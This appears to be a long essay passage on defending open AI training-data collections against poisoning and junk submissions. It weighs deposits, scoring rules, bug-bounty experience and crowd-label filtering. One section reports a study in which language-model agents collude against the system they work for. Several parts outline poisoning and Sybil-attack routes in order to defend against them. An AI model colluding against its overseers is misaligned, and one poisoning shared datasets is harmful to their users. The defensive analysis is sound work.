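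A deposit can be smaller if people also have future earnings to lose. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, calculate this for companies that rent out computing power. Suppose a job pays $1, cheating saves 45 cents, and the network checks one job in ten. A cheat who is caught loses both the payment and the deposit, so the deposit has to exceed $3.50 to make cheating unprofitable. If getting caught would also cost the company $2 in future work, the deposit only has to be more than $1.50. The threat of losing future work is less useful for an open collection, where someone with a bad record can often start again under another name.

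### Agents that can decide not to cheat

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of a deposit. It studies teams of language-model agents that can choose to collude against the system they work for. Unlike the hostile agents in the data simulations, these agents can respond to the prospect of losing money.

Without a deposit for honest behaviour, the agents colluded every time, whichever language model ran them. With a deposit of 1,000 units, agents run by DeepSeek colluded 63% of the time. With the same deposit but no anonymity for agents who reported collusion, the figure rose to 85%.

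This is encouraging for deposits aimed at people who cheat for profit. However, the agents were not submitting training data, and unlike saboteurs, they had no reason to collude unless they profited from it.

### More flipped labels, without a deposit

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, tested a rising share of false labels, which the data simulations leave out, but their test had no deposit. They trained a small neural network to classify wines, using a dataset of only 178 examples. One version used all the data equally, and another kept the 70% of examples that scored best on three things: how similar their effect on the model was to that of other examples, whether someone had verified them, and the contributor's reputation.

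| False labels | Errors, all data used equally | Errors, best-scoring 70% used |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 14.8% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 25.0% | 3.8% |
| 40% | 38.2% | 12.1% |
| 50% | 48.8% | 26.8% |

Here even 10% false labels did a lot of damage to the unprotected model, so the mild effect in some other experiments doesn't hold for every model and dataset. Selecting the best-scoring examples kept errors below 4% until more than 30% of the labels were false. When no labels were false, this selection made the model slightly worse because it threw away good data.

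The result depends on reputations mostly matching the quality of the data, and the researchers generated those reputations themselves. When they gave 40% of the attackers better credentials than typical honest contributors had, the method made about 23% more errors on the wine data than one that ignored credentials, although the results varied widely. A more cautious version, which ignored credentials that didn't fit the other evidence, avoided these extra errors.

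Zahn and colleagues also simulated ten contributors, four of them malicious, to compare judging each example separately with judging contributors by everything they had sent. When the false labels were obvious, judging examples improved the results by 58% and judging contributors improved them by 74%. When the false labels were easy to confuse with the right ones, the improvements were 17% and 88%. A deposit scheme that decides each refund separately doesn't take the contributor's other submissions into account. Refunds could instead depend on a contributor's whole record, but an attacker could respond by sending only a few items from each account.

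## What has happened where open submissions are screened or charged for?

Data networks already in operation tend to pay less for bad data, or charge everyone a small fee, instead of taking a deposit that only bad contributors lose. Their operators publish detailed rules but very little about how much bad data gets through. Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting software flaws, provide better evidence because they received many AI-written reports that took little effort to produce in 2025 and 2026. The curl project received much better reports after it stopped paying for them, but the main cause was probably that AI tools had improved.

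### Data Universe: failed checks shrink the reward

Data Universe collects recent posts from Reddit and X. It is subnet 13 of Bittensor, a blockchain network whose "subnets" each pay people in cryptocurrency for a different AI-related task. Miners collect the posts and validators check them. Macrocosmos' *Data Universe Incentive Mechanism*, the operator's own account, gives this rule for a miner's score:

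score = (value of the data + bonuses) × credibility^2.5

The value of submitted data depends on its amount, source, topic, age and uniqueness. Data more than 30 days old is worth nothing. Validators can request particular topics, and data on those topics then earns more. Validators with more cryptocurrency staked have more say.

Credibility runs from 0 to 1. To measure it, validators collect posts themselves and compare them with the miner's copies. A miner's credibility is a running average of the share of data that matches. The exponent makes the penalty steep:

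| Credibility | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 77% |
| 0.7 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 18% |

The rule penalizes invented posts only if the exponent on credibility is above 1. If a miner with real posts worth 100 points adds invented posts worth another 100, the value doubles to 200 and the credibility halves. Simply multiplying the two would leave the score at 100, so the miner would lose nothing by inventing posts. With an exponent of 2.5, the score falls to 35.

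That example assumes that real and invented posts are worth the same. The default weight for a topic is 0.075 and the highest is 1, so a miner could put all the invented posts in the best-paid topic. If invented posts made up 10% of the data, they would raise its total value to 2.2 times the original, and the lower credibility would only reduce that to 1.7 times. Validators could prevent this by checking the best-paid topics more closely.

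Bittensor pays miners in newly issued cryptocurrency. A miner who cheats earns less until later checks raise the miner's average again, but does not lose a deposit or any earlier earnings. The worst outcome is earning nothing, whereas losing a deposit would leave a cheat worse off than someone who never took part. The rule may therefore deter people who want to be paid, but not a saboteur who doesn't care about the pay.

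The check also tests only whether a miner copied a post faithfully. Someone who wanted to poison the collection could write the posts on Reddit and let honest miners collect them with full credibility. The 30-day limit wouldn't prevent this, because the planted posts would be new.

### Vana: everyone pays for the check

Vana is a network of separate data pools, which it calls DataDAOs. A contributor uploads encrypted data and pays a small fee to have it checked. The fee changes with demand, and Vana's *Data Validation* gives 0.01 VANA, the network's cryptocurrency, as an example. A computer on the network decrypts the data in a protected area that the computer's owner can't see into, runs the pool's checking program and records the result. The owner then collects the fee.

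Vana's *Proof of Contribution* suggests testing whether the data is authentic, new and useful, and whether the contributor has the right to share it. A pool can use some, all or none of these tests and can add its own. It then issues tokens to contributors in proportion to their scores.

Vana's *ChatGPT DataDAO Example* describes a pool of ChatGPT conversations with four checks on submissions. Contributors ask OpenAI for a copy of their chat history, then submit the file and the download link OpenAI emailed them. The validator downloads the file again from the link and compares the two files' checksums to make sure that nobody has altered the submitted copy. Details in the file link it to the contributor's account. The validator also rejects files that are too similar to earlier ones and has a language model grade some of the conversations for coherence and relevance.

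Passing the checksum test is strong evidence that a file came from OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the conversations were genuine, because anyone can ask ChatGPT to repeat a chosen piece of text. The grader may also miss such conversations, because it reads only a sample. If 10 of the 1,000 conversations in a file were poisoned and the grader read 20 at random, there would be an 82% chance that it read none of the poisoned ones.

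A cheat whose data fails gets no tokens and loses the fee, which honest contributors pay too. One advantage over a deposit is that the checker earns the same fee whether the data passes or fails, so it has no reason to reject good data. The table compares both networks with Harris and Waggoner's deposit scheme:

| | Data Universe | Vana | Refundable deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the contributor pays | No deposit | A small fee | A deposit and transaction fees |
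| Who judges the data | Validators, by collecting posts again | A program chosen by the pool | The trained model |
| What bad data costs the sender | Part of the reward | The reward, as well as the fee everyone pays | The deposit |

These accounts of Data Universe and Vana come from their operators. They describe the rules but give no figures for how much bad data the checks catch or miss. Harris and Waggoner's scheme can't provide these figures either, because Microsoft released it as a demonstration rather than a working collection.

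### Do Bittensor's rewards follow quality?

Across Bittensor as a whole, rewards have followed wealth much more closely than performance. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed about 6.7 million daily records from 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. They measured how closely a participant's reward tracked two things: the amount of cryptocurrency staked, and a performance score that the network itself calculates. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no relationship:

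| | Reward and stake | Reward and performance score |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 |

The high figure for validators is partly by design, because Bittensor's rules take their stake into account. The low figure for miners is more worrying, because miners supply the work that the network is supposed to reward.

But the performance scores come from validators' judgements. A miner's score reflects how much validators trust its output, and a validator's score reflects how closely it agrees with other validators. Lui and Sun did not inspect any of the work, so their results can't show how good a subnet's data was. Their records also end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. Both work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, though anyone can check the public records they used.

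Lui and Sun also found that very few people could control the checking. In a typical subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. Validators with more stake have more influence over the final scores, so a handful of them acting together could decide which miners get paid. Lui and Sun propose a cap on how much stake counts, but a rich holder could presumably evade the cap by dividing the money among several wallets, in another Sybil attack.

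### Validators who copy each other's scores

Some Bittensor validators have been paid for checks they didn't do. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the network's developers, reports that these validators copied other validators' scores and earned as much as honest ones, or more. The developers had little reason to invent a fault in their own system, so the report is fairly credible.

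Bittensor rewards validators for agreeing with the consensus, which is a median weighted by stake, so a validator can profit by copying the latest consensus and saving the cost of checking. Copying makes the checking look more thorough than it is. If three validators each miss 30% of bad items independently, only 2.7% of bad items get past all three, but 30% do if two of the validators copy the third.

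Opentensor proposes that validators first submit a hash of their scores and reveal the scores after everyone has committed, so anyone who copies has only old scores to work from. This helps only if the right scores change from round to round, and the paper's proof assumes that they change at random.

The loss from using old scores also has to be fairly large to deter copying. Someone who doesn't want to check anything could lend their stake to an honest validator, who by default keeps 18% of what the stake earns. Copying remains the better choice unless it pays at least 18% less than honest work.

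Hiding the scores doesn't show which ones are right. Opentensor acknowledges that some tasks, such as summarising text, have no known correct answer to check against. It also suggests occasional tests with known answers, with a penalty that grows as the tests become rarer. If one item in 100 is a test, the penalty for failing it has to be about 100 times what a cheat saves on each item. Withholding the pay for one item would be far too small a penalty, which is a reason to take deposits from the people who check data as well as from those who send it.

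### An originality rule for predictions

Numerai, a hedge fund that buys predictions from outside data scientists, has used a rule much like duplicate rejection. In an undated announcement, the fund said that a set of predictions could earn money only if it was original, meaning uncorrelated with those already submitted, and passed two other tests, called concordance and consistency.

The rule removes the profit from copying, but it can also hurt people who haven't copied. Two people who correctly predict the same thing will have similar answers, so the second may lose out. Numerai conceded that its checks were "imperfect, and sometimes gameable" and published the code so that users could improve them. It argued that keeping the code secret would not have protected the checks for long, because the tournament was big enough for cheats to put a lot of work into beating them.

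### What happened when curl stopped paying

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that there are about 30 billion copies of it in use. From April 2019, anyone who reported a real security flaw in curl could earn a reward. By the time the project ended the rewards on 31 January 2026, it had confirmed 87 flaws through the programme, and reporters had received over $100,000.

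As with an open training set, reports take little effort to send and a lot to check. Stenberg estimated that three or four members of a seven-person security team each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report. Before 2025, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 that fell below 5%, which Stenberg blamed on both AI-written junk and worse reports from people. Even by his lowest estimates, the team then spent at least 30 hours of work for every vulnerability it confirmed, up from about 10.

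The record since then doesn't fit a simple story about money:

| Period | Rewards? | Number of reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Lower | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | At least twice the 2024 rate | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Fell substantially | No figure |
| Spring 2026 | No | About twice the 2025 rate | About 15 to 16% |

The last percentage comes from daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's April post. Both are titled *High-Quality Chaos*. In the post (Stenberg, 2026), he reported that junk was no longer a problem.

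The fall in February suggests that some people had been sending reports only for the money. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a bounty platform, to GitHub, and Stenberg wondered whether the move had contributed. He moved it back on 1 March, still without rewards. The number of reports then rose above its previous level, so money can't have been the only reason people sent them.

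Paying rewards also does not explain why curl had so much more trouble than other projects. In HackerOne's figures for the previous year, reports to curl rose sharply, while reports to other projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, changed little or fell slightly.

Better tools are a more likely explanation for the improvement. When someone on social media asked what curl had changed, the reply, apparently from Stenberg's account, bagder, was "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". According to daily.dev, Stenberg's poll found the same trend at dozens of other major projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI. They were usually accurate, though much too long, and often included a working demonstration of the problem.

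A curl developer can run that demonstration and see whether the program fails, but there is often no such test for a label or chatbot reply in training data. The improvement at curl also came from people trying to find real flaws, whereas a saboteur could just as easily use better AI tools to write more convincing poisoned data.

### When good submissions are the problem

The better reports have burdened curl's developers more than the junk reports did. About ten were arriving each day around 24 October 2026 (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 2026). Earlier that month, the project had released a version that fixed 22 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). A refundable deposit would not have reduced this workload, because people with valid reports would have got their money back.

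Instead, from 26 October, the project asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone could help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that over 90% of recent reports had fallen below high severity. The project also reduced the number of proposed code changes each contributor could have open at once to two. Both ideas could work for a training set, though contributors could easily evade such a limit with extra accounts, and public review would show an attacker which items had passed.

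### Google and Bugcrowd still had junk

By contrast, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the reward programme for its open-source software on 1 October 2026. It cited a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google still accepts some of these reports through other programmes and has promised an update in early 2027.

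Google had been offering money and curl had not, so the contrast between them is some evidence that rewards attract junk submissions. The evidence is weak because Google gave no figures and the two may attract different people.

The queue at Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, grew to more than four times its usual size after three weeks of AI-written reports. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* dates the surge to March 2026 and describes most of the reports as false or low-quality. Many were near-duplicates built from the same template.

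Bugcrowd traced some of the reports to security firms that were training their own AI systems. These firms sent vague reports from several accounts and used Bugcrowd's verdicts on which findings were valid as free training labels. An attacker could likewise learn what an open training set accepts by submitting variations and seeing which ones pass. A deposit would at least make each rejection cost money. If each report required a $100 deposit, a firm that sent 1,000 reports and had 950 rejected would lose $95,000.

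Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts that it catches farming submissions, and anyone with ten invalid reports has to prove their identity before sending more. Ten invalid reports in a row lead to a review and may lead to a 30-day suspension. These rules limit what a single account can do, but an attacker could still evade them by using many accounts (a Sybil attack).

### Charging for a report

Cohen proposed his deposit of about $100 in response to speculative reports written with AI. He argues that reports with a 1% chance of being right used to be rare because writing one took more work than checking it. With AI, writing one takes almost no work, but the company offering the reward still has to check it.

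Whether a $100 deposit is enough depends on the reward. curl's rewards averaged about $1,150 per confirmed flaw, so with that deposit, a report that took no effort would be worth sending only with at least an 8% chance of success. This would have discouraged people from sending the typical report of 2025, which had less than a 5% chance, but not that of earlier years, which had more than 15%. If the reward were $10,000, the break-even chance would fall to 1%, and Cohen's long shots would again be worth sending.

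This assumes that the project keeps the deposit for every report it doesn't confirm, which could be very unfair. In November 2026, curl received 45 reports from a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic. The curl project had asked to join the service, so these weren't open submissions, but they show how much depends on what counts as a bad report. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

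| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only 11% of the reports described vulnerabilities, but 91% pointed to something that needed fixing. If the project had taken a $100 deposit for each report and kept it unless the report described a vulnerability, the sender would have lost $4,000, including $3,600 on reports of real bugs. The 11% isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because curl had recently become stricter about what it called a vulnerability.

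In January, Stenberg considered charging reporters but decided against it. Taking payments from many countries is complicated, disputes and refunds create extra work, and a charge would put off some people who had found real flaws. He thought it simpler to stop paying rewards, but didn't rule out a charge later.

A few bounty programmes charge for submissions. Decred's $5 deposit, described earlier, is refundable. The Ethereum Foundation requires a small, non-refundable payment in its cryptocurrency before anyone can submit a report. Nobody receives the payment, so the foundation can't profit by rejecting good reports, and Cohen's worry about scam programmes doesn't apply.

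Immunefi's *Where 92% of Web3's Critical Bugs Are Reported* advertises "pay-to-submit pricing" to keep out spam, but doesn't list the price or whether it is refundable. The platform's largest reward was $10 million. Someone hoping for that much would pay a hypothetical $100 fee even if their report had only a one in 100,000 chance of earning it.

A small non-refundable charge may work for bounties because a valid report can earn far more than the charge. Contributors to a training set usually earn little or nothing, so the same charge could drive away most of the honest ones. There is also no good measurement of how well these charges work. Neither the Ethereum Foundation nor Immunefi gives figures for junk reports before and after its charge. On its form, the foundation warns of slow replies because of a large increase in reports, but it doesn't make clear whether the increase came before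 or after the charge.

Other programmes rely on a reporter's past record. In early 2026, the Node.js software project began to require a minimum reputation score on HackerOne (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). One of Cohen's readers recommends the rule used by Sherlock, which runs security contests. To be paid there, participants need at least two valid findings, and more than 20% of their submissions must be valid.

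Sherlock's rule resembles Data Universe's credibility score because in both, bad submissions reduce what a person can earn from good ones. The requirement for two valid findings also makes it harder to start again with a new account. Laszka (2016) compared several such policies in a mathematical model, including one that rewards people directly for their accuracy. Strict policies reduced the number of invalid reports, but also the number of valid ones.

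## Which honest contributors do these defences shut out?

The defences mainly shut out honest people whose labels differ from the model's or the majority's, and those who can't afford to tie up or lose a deposit. An honest label can differ because the example is ambiguous, because the contributor holds a minority view, or because the model hasn't yet learned about something new. A check that measures only agreement can't distinguish these cases from bad data.

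### When there is no single right label

Harris and Waggoner give the example of "The movie is okay", which a contributor has to label either "happy" or "sad". Both labels are reasonable, but the model's prediction will match only one of them, and anyone who picks the other loses the deposit.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that people disagree on over 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two collections of human judgements of chatbot replies, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. At those rates, at least 225 of every 1,000 examples would be ones where someone could lose a deposit without simply having made a mistake. The paper defines an error as a label that someone gave for an invalid reason, and a check that receives only the label has no information about the reason.

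### Being first with something new

Because a perceptron learns only from labels it disagrees with, every item that teaches it something starts out on course to lose its deposit.

Suppose the model gives "great" a weight of +3 and "flop", which it has not yet learned anything about, a weight of 0. Someone submits the review "A great big flop" with the correct label, "unfavourable". If the other words have no weight, the review scores +3. Training lowers both weights by one, but the score is then +1 and the model still classifies the review as favourable. If nobody submits anything similar before the waiting time ends, the contributor loses the deposit. If a second person does, the score falls to −1 and both can get their deposits back, so it is safer to let someone else submit first.

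### What happens when filters remove the people who disagree

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether common spam filters remove spammers or just people with unusual opinions. They needed data that still included the answers of known spammers, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable:

| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
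|---|---|---|
| What people did | Judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were harmful | Answered 16 questions about their experience of crowd work |
| Answer scale | 3 points | 7 points |
| People | 123 | 207 |
| Known spammers | 19 | 40 |

The researchers compared three ways of scoring people by their answers. MACE estimates how likely each person is to give the true answer and models the habits of those who aren't trying. CrowdTruth measures how closely each person agrees with the others, and counts disagreement less on ambiguous items. The third method averages each person's Cohen's kappa with every other person. They removed the lowest-scoring people, a few more at a time, and compared the results with those from removing people at random.

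A filter that removes nobody is right about 81% of the time, because most people aren't spammers. On the survey, no method ever classified people more accurately than that. On DICES-350, MACE and Cohen's kappa beat this baseline as long as they removed fewer than 10% of people, and did best at 2 to 4%. CrowdTruth's accuracy soon fell below the baseline as it removed more people.

The filters also made the remaining answers less varied. Fleisig and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer to a question and highest when the answers are evenly spread. Entropy generally fell as each of the three methods removed more people, and it fell fastest with CrowdTruth.

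They then measured how far the average answer moved from the genuine participants' average. Suppose seven people rate a conversation 0 for harmless and three rate it 2 for harmful, so the average is 0.6. If a filter removes two of those three, the average drops to 0.25, and the conversation looks safer than the ten raters judged it to be. On the survey, this error changed little until the filters had removed about 5% of people, and then grew. On DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods.

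The filters did badly because they are better at detecting random answers than repeated ones. When the researchers added artificial spammers who answered at random, all three methods detected them fairly well. When they instead always gave the most common answer, all three methods failed on the survey, and only MACE succeeded on DICES-350. Most of the real spammers were indistinguishable from everyone else, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always clicks "harmless" will often agree with the majority, perhaps more often than a careful person with a minority view.

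Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of people on the basis of their answers alone. That limit allows removing six people from DICES-350 and ten from the survey, so even a perfect filter would leave 13 of the 19 spammers in DICES-350 and 30 of the 40 in the survey. To catch the rest, they suggest checking how long people spend on the task, their past acceptance rates, and their answers to test questions with a clear right answer.

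These findings come from only two datasets, and earlier researchers may have misjudged some of the people they identified as spammers from manual checks, attention tests and other evidence. Deposit schemes also compare labels with a model rather than with other people. But a model trained on majority labels is likely to reproduce the majority's view, so I expect the same people to lose out.

### Four times the forfeits

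Take two honest contributors who each send 100 items. One disagrees with the reference model on 5% of them and the other on 20%, and the model doesn't change its answers during the wait. Using the invented values from the earlier deposit example, each deposit is $5.50, each item costs 20 cents in fees, and each accepted item is worth 50 cents to the contributor:

| | Disagrees on 5% | Disagrees on 20% |
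|---|---|---|
| Deposits lost | 5 | 20 |
| Money forfeited | $27.50 | $110.00 |
| Fees | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Value of accepted items | $47.50 | $40.00 |
| Overall result | $0 | −$90.00 |

The first contributor just breaks even, because $5.50 is the most that someone with a 5% failure rate can afford. The second forfeits four times as much, even if the model is wrong every time they disagree. If the second contributor leaves, the collection loses 80 undisputed items as well as the 20 that could have corrected the model. The second contributor could instead stay, use the free public model to find those 20, and withhold them.

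Crowd workers seem to leave when they expect rejection. In an experiment in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), 267 workers could see their rating and knew that the requester would accept work only above 96%. Two hundred stopped once they fell below that threshold. Stricter thresholds didn't make people more accurate, and workers who knew that 70% was enough still averaged 94%. The 96% rule thus changed who took part, and it was too strict for a typical careful worker.

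### Who can afford a deposit?

A deposit also excludes people before anyone has judged their data. Someone who sends ten items a day at $5.50 each, with a seven-day wait, always has about $385 tied up. The risk is worst for newcomers, who don't yet know how often the model will disagree with them. A contributor with a 5% failure rate has a 40% chance of losing at least one of the first ten deposits. At a 20% failure rate, the chance is 89%.

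Newcomers may also have to buy cryptocurrency and set up a wallet before they can submit a label. Harris and Waggoner acknowledge that many won't be used to deposits, though they point out that popular blockchains already charge small fees. Stenberg raised a similar concern about bug reports in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). He called a refundable charge "a rather hostile way" for an open project to treat people, and noted that neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting one.

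The best evidence on how deposits change who takes part comes from medicine. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) offered some smokers about $800 for quitting. Others could get the same total, but $150 of it was their own money, which they had to deposit first and would lose if they kept smoking. Of the people offered the plain reward, 90.0% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered the deposit.

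Among the few people who would accept either offer, the quit rate was an estimated 13.2 percentage points higher with the deposit than with the reward. But so many others turned the deposit down that only 10.2% of everyone offered it quit for six months, compared with 15.7% of those offered the reward. A data collection that requires a deposit could likewise end up with contributors who are more careful but far fewer in number.

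A follow-up analysis by Halpern, French and colleagues, *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Reward- and Deposit-based Financial Incentives*, found that, relative to rewards, deposits also appealed more to men, white people, people with higher incomes and those who rarely missed a bill. Quitting smoking is a very different task from labelling data, so the exact figures won't carry over. But if a training set lost the groups that deposits appealed to less, it would lose their views too, and cleaning the data afterwards couldn't recover them.

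People may mind a deposit much less if a payment they have just received covers it. *Financial incentives and deposit contracts to promote HIV retesting in Uganda* describes a pilot in which over 90% of participants made a deposit no larger than the payment they had received for being tested. In the main trial, the deposit was twice the payment they received at that visit, and only 14% made one. The researchers suspect the size of the deposit was the reason, although they didn't compare the two amounts in one experiment. A collection that pays for data could hold back part of the first payment instead of asking for cash. Harris and Waggoner's deposit scheme couldn't do this because it makes no payment that could be held back.

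Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, makes the same point about academic journals, some of which charge authors to submit a paper. A later refund doesn't help an author who can't afford the charge upfront. Letting authors pay afterwards would help, but only if the journal can enforce payment, which a smart contract can't do. Fourie also argues that a charge selects for authors who most value the attempt, and they may not have the best papers. In a training set, the contributor who most values getting an item accepted could be a company that wants to steer the model.

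### Someone else pays the deposit

Harris and Waggoner suggest that a third party could accept contributions through its own website, check the data and cover the deposits. Contributors then wouldn't need a wallet or any money. But the third party loses $5.50 whenever the model's prediction differs from the label on an item it has passed on. A contributor whose labels differ from the predictions 20% of the time costs it an average of $1.10 per item, so it has a reason to turn away the same people the deposit would have driven out.

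If the third party checks badly, this remedy lets a saboteur send poisoned data at someone else's expense. Harris and Waggoner's version without money, which rewards contributors with points and badges, removes the barrier completely, but it also means a saboteur risks losing only points.

### Appeals

In an appeal, a human reviewer checks an item the model rejected. If a review takes five minutes and the reviewer earns $15 an hour, each appeal costs $1.25. If a collection wrongly rejects 5% of 100,000 honest items, appeals for all 5,000 would cost $6,250. Cheats would appeal too, since a language model can write a plausible excuse for them. If refunds cause too many arguments, Cohen suggests charging a non-refundable fee instead, but then contributors with good data pay too.

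Reviewers who hear appeals may share the majority's view, so they should ask whether the contributor had a valid reason for the label, not whether they would have chosen it. They can also return the deposit without adding the item to the training set. Doing so is fairer to the contributor and keeps doubtful data out of the model, but an attacker who wins such appeals can keep submitting bad data while paying little more than the transaction fees.

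### Smaller deposits for people with a good record

A discount for established contributors rewards reliability, but newcomers have to earn it first. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, studied a similar rule on Mechanical Turk, where many better-paid tasks are open only to workers with 5,000 approved tasks. Kummerfeld estimated from workers' reports that reaching this number takes about 2.25 months of mostly poorly paid work.

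The requirement was also higher than it needed to be. Kummerfeld gave two language tasks to workers with different records, about 15 in each group, and found that lowering the minimum to 2,500 approvals would not have substantially reduced quality. The approval rate mattered more, since workers below 99% did consistently worse. But the study was done before chatbots were widely available, and Xu and Malkin's findings suggest that a good record is now a weaker sign of good work.

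A discount does little for someone who often disagrees with the model, because that person may never build up the record, and it helps a patient attacker more. If 200 accepted items reduce the deposit from $5.50 to $1, and half of all poisoned items pass the check, getting 250 poisoned items accepted would cost about $1,475 without the discount. An attacker who first sends 200 easy items, for $40 in fees, would spend about $390 in total. The collection's operators could withdraw the discount after a few failures, but then honest people with unusual data would lose it too.

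### Limits instead of charges

Instead of charging newcomers, a collection could limit how much they send. GitHub (2026) does this in its public bug bounty, where people without a sufficient record on HackerOne get a limited number of submissions while they build one.

Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, compares limits with fees in a mathematical model of academic publishing. Suppose each author has eight papers, reviewers can handle an average of two per author, and half the authors are twice as sensitive to fees as the rest. A fee high enough to keep submissions at that level shuts out the more sensitive half, while the others submit four papers each. A limit of two papers each gives everyone the same access and makes them choose their best work. The result assumes that a paper's value has an upper bound and that authors can rank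 their own papers correctly.

Limits fail against a Sybil attack if accounts are free. With a limit of five items per account, an attacker needs only 50 accounts to send 250. Waiving the charge for occasional contributors has the same weakness. IJCAI-ECAI 2026's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) charges $100 for each paper submitted to the AI conference, but waives the fee if none of the paper's authors has another submission. A training set that waived the deposit on each account's first item would let someone with 250 accounts send 250 items without risking any money. Identity checks like Bugcrowd's would make limits and waivers safer, but they exclude people who lack documents or need to stay anonymous.

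### Keeping several labels

Storing every label lets a collection accept disagreement instead of penalising it. If six people label "The movie is okay" as happy and four as sad, the collection can record 60% and 40% and return all ten deposits. It could refund the deposit for any label that at least 20% of people chose. Someone who labels a plainly hostile review as favourable would then still lose the deposit if nine others disagreed. This approach requires up to ten times as much labelling, and it doesn't help the first person to submit something new, since there are no other labels yet.

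The stored labels still mix honest disagreement with mistakes, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) explains. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes separating random error, which is always noise, from differences that come from a hard item or from the people labelling it, which may be worth keeping. This requires several labels from the same people, and an attacker can avoid leaving that record by using each account only once.

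The 20% rule also makes false labels easier to protect. If nine honest people label a hostile review "unfavourable", an attacker needs ten accounts to outvote them, but only three to reach 20% and get every deposit back.
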